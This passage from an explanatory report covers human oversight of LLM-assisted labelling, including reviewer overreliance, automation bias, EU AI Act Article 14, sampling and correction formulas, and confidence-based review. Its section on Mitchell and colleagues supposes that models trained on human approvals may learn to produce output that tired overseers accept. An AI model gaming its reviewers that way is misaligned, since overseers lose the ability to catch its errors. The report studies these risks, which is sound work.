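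The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once. Late in the course, they added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, and a way for tutors to share comments with one another. The filter made the work more interesting and the sharing created a sense of community, but the tutors still couldn't tell whether their comments mattered.

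These are self-reports from eight people, and Faas and colleagues focused on how the participants experienced the work, not on how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Still, an analyst whose overrides never affect the next run could easily come to feel the same way.

### Signs in mouse and keyboard logs

A tool can record how reviewers work as well as what they change. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting by 77 people who used an LLM to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible false information in the model's answers and measured overreliance by how much that information influenced people's finished work.

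People who relied less on the model tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who relied more on it often skipped that reading, pasted whole sections and kept returning to the model's answers. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted false information.

These correlations come from an experiment rather than from observing people at work, and the researchers set time limits that made the model's help necessary. The signs also may not carry over to labelling tools, because reviewers who tick boxes don't paste anything.

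In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people paused more on tasks where they fixed the silent defect. They spent 62% of their time not typing on those tasks, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing rate and the amount of mouse movement didn't distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. But logs don't show whether someone who paused was thinking or distracted. One person the researchers interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while an AI agent worked.

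Users can also appear to be checking without exposing any errors. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did something beyond the required check, such as rerunning an example. These efforts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 of these tasks, and in five of those the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant. In a log that counted extra checks, 92% of the reviews would have looked diligent, but participants fixed only 39% of the defects.

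### What people say about checking less

Before that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful thought. The users said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

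Some did this knowingly, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had done it. One began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

These accounts are all self-reported. The interviewers asked for examples of careless acceptance, so the answers can't show how common it is, and interviewees couldn't describe lapses that were never discovered. In the later experiment, participants were usually confident in code whose defects they had missed, which supports part of the interviewees' account. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so catch rates in experiments may be lower than in work where mistakes have real consequences.

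### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current AI systems weaken the abilities people need to oversee them: attention, knowledge of the task and a willingness to doubt. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and automation leaves them less of it to do. The paper is about agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but much of its argument could apply to reviewing labels. Agents also produce more material than anyone can follow, and they ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. If developers then train models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce output that tired people accept.

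The cited evidence is strongest on the shortcuts people take when checking. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that experts check superficially, but not that they used to check more carefully.

The paper's best evidence for a loss of skill is an observational study that linked exposure to AI with a risk of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed. The paper also cites brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people writing essays with an LLM. The task may simply have taken less effort, and writing with an LLM is a different activity from reviewing its output. Other evidence comes from a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and a doctor's account of giving up AI note-taking, all self-reports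 from people who chose to write about a bad experience.

Much of this evidence concerns people who hand work over to AI. An analyst who reads every comment before accepting its label still practises reading comments, though she gets less practice at choosing labels from scratch. Reviewers can even improve. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results, though they may only have learned to expect traps. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, however, people continued to make a faulty AI's errors after it was switched off.

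The argument is therefore plausible but largely untested for people who review labels. A good test would follow reviewers for months and compare their skills with those of colleagues who did the same work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. A labelling tool is closer to a search engine in this respect, so their argument applies less to it. They also argue that better explanations and records will not solve the problem, because explanations can themselves mislead and no interface fully prevents fatigue in long sessions. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

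They also suggest watching for reviewers who override less over time, or who speed up while approving as much as before, but a better model could produce both signs. They also recommend planting known errors, which is more informative. They caution that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to grade students or filter job applications. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. The Act doesn't list sorting consultation responses as a high-risk use, and it doesn't bind UK government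 departments using Consult within the UK.

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as grading and hiring. Organisations should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them.

If a tool like Consult graded students, its tickboxes would probably satisfy Article 14's requirement that people can override a result. It would be harder to show that reviewers remained alert to automation bias. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, and a log showing that they changed 27% of the grades wouldn't show how many wrong grades they accepted. Checking their decisions against independent labels or planted errors would provide better evidence.

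Other practices described here would fit the Article less well. The statistics tutors read conversations only after students had seen the assistant's answers, too late to block bad ones. Late review of grades could still work if the reviewer could change them. A process like the Google team's would be harder to defend if it rejected job applicants, because reviewers couldn't override rejections they never saw.

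## Speed against control: how much of the output to check

Reading all 2,000 comments on the bus plan would take the analyst 33 hours at a minute each, while a sample of 200 would take a little over three. A minute is a reasonable guess, since Consult's reviewers typically spent about 20 seconds on a response and workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues averaged about a minute on an excerpt. Even at 20 seconds each, the full set would take 11 hours. How many comments she needs to read depends on what she will do with the results.

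### Exploring, counting and deciding

Suppose she wants to find problems the council hasn't thought of. The model files 60 comments under "access to health care", and 20 of them don't belong there. She reads all 60 in an hour and ignores the 20, so each misfiled comment takes her a minute. Omissions also do limited harm, as long as several residents raise the same problem. If 60 people mention missed appointments and the model finds 40 of their comments, she still learns about the appointments. But she could miss a problem that only one resident mentions.

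Output that is good enough for exploring isn't good enough for a report stating that 3% of residents have lost access to health care, because readers of that figure can't remove the false leads. If the tool shows a count beside each theme, a number an analyst glanced at while exploring can easily end up in the report unchecked.

Decisions about individuals need even more checking. If a model grades 2,000 students' essays and gets 95% right, 100 students have the wrong grade, and knowing the error rate doesn't correct their grades. Someone has to review each grade, or at least each one that could change what happens to a student.

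### What a random sample can show

Checking a random sample lets the user estimate how often the model is wrong. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) describes a software package in which an LLM lists what fictional characters do and which traits their actions suggest. The user then rates 100 randomly chosen annotations, shown alongside the original text. For the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, 95% of the sample was correct (interval 89% to 98%), so up to about one in nine of all the annotations could be questionable or wrong.

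These ratings don't cover actions that the model left out. When Rosenbusch had a model annotate *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced 578 annotations working a chapter at a time and 1,981 working in sections of about two pages. Samples of 50 annotations from each run were about equally accurate. Some of the extra annotations may split one action into several, but a user who checked only accuracy would find little difference between the two runs, even though one returned more than three times as many annotations.

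If the bus analyst checked only the 60 comments filed under "access to health care", she would also overlook the comments that the model missed, which are among the other 1,940. If the model missed 20, a random sample of 200 from those 1,940 would contain about two of them.

The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, uses the standard formula

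*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

where *p* is the expected share and *e* is the margin of error at 95% confidence. With *p* at 0.5, the most demanding case, a margin of five percentage points requires 385 records. The size of the full dataset matters surprisingly little. After the usual adjustment for a finite dataset, the analyst would need 323 of her 2,000 comments, and someone with 50,000 comments would need 382. At a minute each, that person would spend about six hours instead of 833.

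A random sample can contain no errors even when the data contains many. If 3% of the 2,000 comments are labelled wrongly, or 60 comments, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked 24 randomly chosen items that an LLM had extracted from clinical trial documents and confirmed all of them. By the same calculation, there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if almost 12% of such items were wrong.

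These calculations assume that the analyst recognises every error. If the analyst looks at the model's labels first and catches only 40% of the wrong ones, finding no errors in a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of more than 7%.

### Correcting a total

When a model makes one kind of mistake more than another, its counts are biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to remove the bias using records that people have labelled. They illustrate the method with a model that finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest.

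Suppose 400 of the 2,000 comments, or 20%, are really about access to health care. The model finds 360 of them and wrongly flags 480 of the other 1,600. It reports 840 comments, or 42%, more than twice the true share. To work back, the analyst subtracts the false-flag rate from the reported share and divides by the difference between the two rates:

(0.42 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.12/0.60 = 0.20

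The correction fixes the total but leaves the individual records unchanged. The theme still contains 480 comments that don't belong in it and lacks 40 that do. If the true share were 75%, the model would report exactly 75% even without the correction, because the two kinds of mistake would cancel out, but 15% of its labels would still be wrong.

The analyst has to estimate the 90% and the 30% from labels she made without seeing the model's answers. Suppose she looks at those answers first, accepts 60% of the model's mistakes and never rejects a correct label. Her labels then show 33% of the comments as being about health care. Judged against those labels, the model seems to find 98% of the health care comments and wrongly flag only 14% of the rest. The formula then gives 33% instead of 20%, because it adjusts the model's total to match labels that the model influenced.

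*WhoSaidIt* avoids this by revealing the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own. Its annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but for many labels they found only about half of the cases. A total corrected with such labels would also be too low. A colleague who settles the disagreements blind could recover some of the missed cases.

The analyst can also estimate the share of comments on a topic from her labels for a random sample, without using the model. If she labels 200 comments and finds 40 about health care, her estimate is 20%, give or take 5.5 percentage points. If she uses the same 200 labels in the correction formula, the margin is about 10 points, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

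Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected total is more precise than the human sample. If there are many human labels and the model is equally accurate on true and false cases, its accuracy must exceed about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise only if the share of true cases is between 17% and 83%. On a conference poster, they report that none of the models they evaluated on a set of chatbot comparisons was good enough yet.

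### Combining a human sample with the model's labels

The analyst can get a more precise estimate from the same 200 comments by using the model's labels. Suppose the model flagged 84 of them and she agrees with 36 of those flags, but she also finds 4 that belong among the 116 it didn't flag. Applying those proportions to all 840 flagged comments and all 1,160 others gives 360 + 40 = 400, or 20%, with a margin of about 4.9 points instead of 5.5. The gain is small because this model's labels only weakly predict her decisions.

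In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) generalises this approach and calculates how many human reviews it needs. The number depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With an *R*² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings give the same precision as 200 human reviews alone. For the analyst, that would cut reviewing time from three hours and 20 minutes to just over one hour. More model ratings can't reduce the number of human reviews below 60, because people still have to measure the variation that the model doesn't predict.

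Researchers must estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, they will plan too few reviews. If the true value were 0.50, the 65 reviews would be equivalent to about 126 human reviews instead of 200. Kim also treats the human rating as correct, so the formula doesn't account for careless reviewers.

People can review more records of the kinds the model predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, the model's predictions have an *R*² of 0.8 for half of 1,000 records and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan is to review 33 records from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. That is about seven fewer than the 101 or so needed when reviewing the same share of both halves.

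*Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) combined human and LLM labels for 1,000 videos and found that 100 to 200 human labels were enough for reasonably stable estimates. The sample has to come from the data being analysed, though. If the analyst reused proportions from last year's comments, half of which were about health care, she would estimate this year's share at 39% instead of 20%. Lee and colleagues' formula would still give 20%, provided the model's two error rates hadn't changed.

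### When labelling errors change a conclusion

Errors that barely affect accuracy can still create a false difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger residents commented, and 20% of each group lost access to health care. Older residents more often begin with a compliment, which misleads the model, so it finds 60% of their cases and 90% of the younger residents' cases, with no false positives. Although 95% of the labels are right, the results show 12% of older residents affected and 18% of younger ones. The council could wrongly conclude that younger people need more help.

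Avoiding such bias requires the errors to average zero for every combination of the characteristics being compared, according to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that the errors can otherwise exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. Models also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of bias in LLM annotators, notes that researchers who change models halfway through a project could therefore reverse their findings without changing the analysis.

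Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They used 18 LLMs to label texts for 37 social science tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contained more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. High F1 scores didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions, since some tasks with scores above 0.93 had error rates above 50%.

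The 31% figure probably overstates the practical harm. A result counted as wrong if it crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even when the estimate had hardly moved, and errors were most common near that threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Baumann and colleagues also tested what was in effect a partial override, replacing the model's labels with human ones for a sample of records and keeping the rest. False differences still appeared in at least 30% of cases where none existed. With 100 human labels alone, the rate was about 10%. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but they missed many more real ones. Averaged over all the hypotheses, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included an LLM.

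A newer study, *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026), is more favourable to combining model output with human labels. Wang and Li used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They then estimated differences between groups, such as how the amount of hate speech varied between websites. In all nine pairings of model and dataset, combining the model's output with a human-labelled sample gave more accurate estimates than that sample alone.

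The table shows the typical error with Claude Sonnet 5, in percentage points.

| Data | Human sample alone | Model alone | Human sample and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in comments | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Types of protest | 5.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The uncorrected model did best on the protest data. But an analyst without human labels can't tell whether her data are more like the protests or the comments. Wang and Li measured how far estimates were from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance, so their results on the value of a correction can differ and both be correct.

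Wang and Li had the models give a probability for every category instead of a single label. Keeping all the probabilities, rather than only the top category, reduced the error of the combined estimates by up to 4%.

### Checking the doubtful records first

An analyst who wants to fix individual labels will find more mistakes if she starts with those that have the lowest confidence. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, sending people these labels is the most common way to divide work between people and an LLM. In the clinical trial study, experts rejected five of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and none of the 24 chosen at random.

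Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had four LLMs rate the clarifying questions a search engine asks and combined their answers. A person reviewed a rating if the models' average confidence was low or if their confidence levels differed widely. This reduced the number of ratings people had to check by 24% to 45%, depending on the task.

That review was a simulation. Whenever the rule flagged a rating, the researchers replaced it with an existing human label, then measured the results against the same human labels. Every reviewed rating therefore counted as correct, as though reviewers never missed an error. The rule also compared the models' confidence rather than their ratings, so it could pass an item that the models confidently rated differently.

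The main weakness of checking only the most doubtful answers is that it can miss confident mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small open models on questions about company accounts. Checking the 20% of answers that were most doubtful, judging by the models' own output, would have found 32% to 38% of all errors, compared with 20% for a random check. But it would have found only 7% to 25% of the errors that a model repeated in all eight further attempts at the question. For one of the three models, random checking would have found about twice as many of these repeated errors.

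Signals from inside the models did better, exposing 26% to 40% of the confident errors. Reading these signals requires access to a model's internal calculations, which most commercial services don't give. A detector trained on one set of financial questions worked poorly on another.

A model's confidence can be a less useful guide to its errors when the model was trained on another model's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a classifier trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of its errors with more than 90% confidence. With labels from LLMs, the range was 11% to 39%.

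Another approach is to review the records on which two models disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* argues that this also reduces anchoring, because the reviewer sees two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion. The approach misses records on which both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

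Suppose two models each mislabel 200 of the 2,000 comments. Both get 80 of the same comments wrong, and they give the same wrong label to 48 of those. They disagree on 272 comments, which the analyst can read in four and a half hours. These include 152 of the first model's 200 mistakes. On the other 48, the models agree on the wrong label, which the analyst could mistake for independent confirmation that the label is right.

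Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

An analyst also can't estimate the overall error rate from a directed check unless she accounts for how she chose the records. Suppose she checks 100 of the 400 most doubtful comments and 100 of the other 1,600, choosing at random within each group, and finds 30 errors in the first sample and two in the second. The raw error rate is 16%. But each comment in the first sample represents four, and each in the second represents 16, so the estimate for all 2,000 comments is 120 + 32 = 152 errors, or 7.6%. If she had checked none of the 1,600, she would have no estimate of the errors among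 them.

### Time, errors and control compared

The table applies each method to the original 2,000 comments, of which the model filed 300 under the wrong theme. The assumptions are that each comment takes a minute to check and that a reviewer who can see the model's labels catches 40% of errors. For directed review, a further assumption is that confidence predicts errors about as well as in Wang's study, where the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence contained roughly a fifth of the errors.

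| Method | Time | Errors found | Control kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 33 hours | 120 of 300 | A person decides every label, but may spoil right ones |
| Random sample of 200, labelled without seeing the model's answers | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 30, if her labels are right | She can correct the totals, but not labels outside the sample |
| Directed review of the 200 most doubtful | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 24 of the 60 in view | She decides the doubtful labels, while confident errors remain |
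| Editing a rule | A few minutes, plus a minute for each changed record she checks | All those that share the pattern, if the rule works | She sets the standard, but the rule may change right labels too |

Editing a rule can fix the most errors per hour, as some of Attune's users found when one change moved many scores. The model mislabelled 40 of the 60 comments that open with a compliment, and an instruction to file comments by their complaint could correct all 40. But the analyst has to notice the pattern first, and a random sample of 200 comments would contain only about four of those 40.

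She also has to check that the edit worked. A second random sample of 200 would be a poor test, because fixing 40 errors lowers the error rate only from 15% to 13%, and the sample's margin of error is about five points. Reading every comment whose label changed would show her which changes were right, but not which comments the rule should have changed and didn't. It would take an hour at most if the rule affected only those 60.
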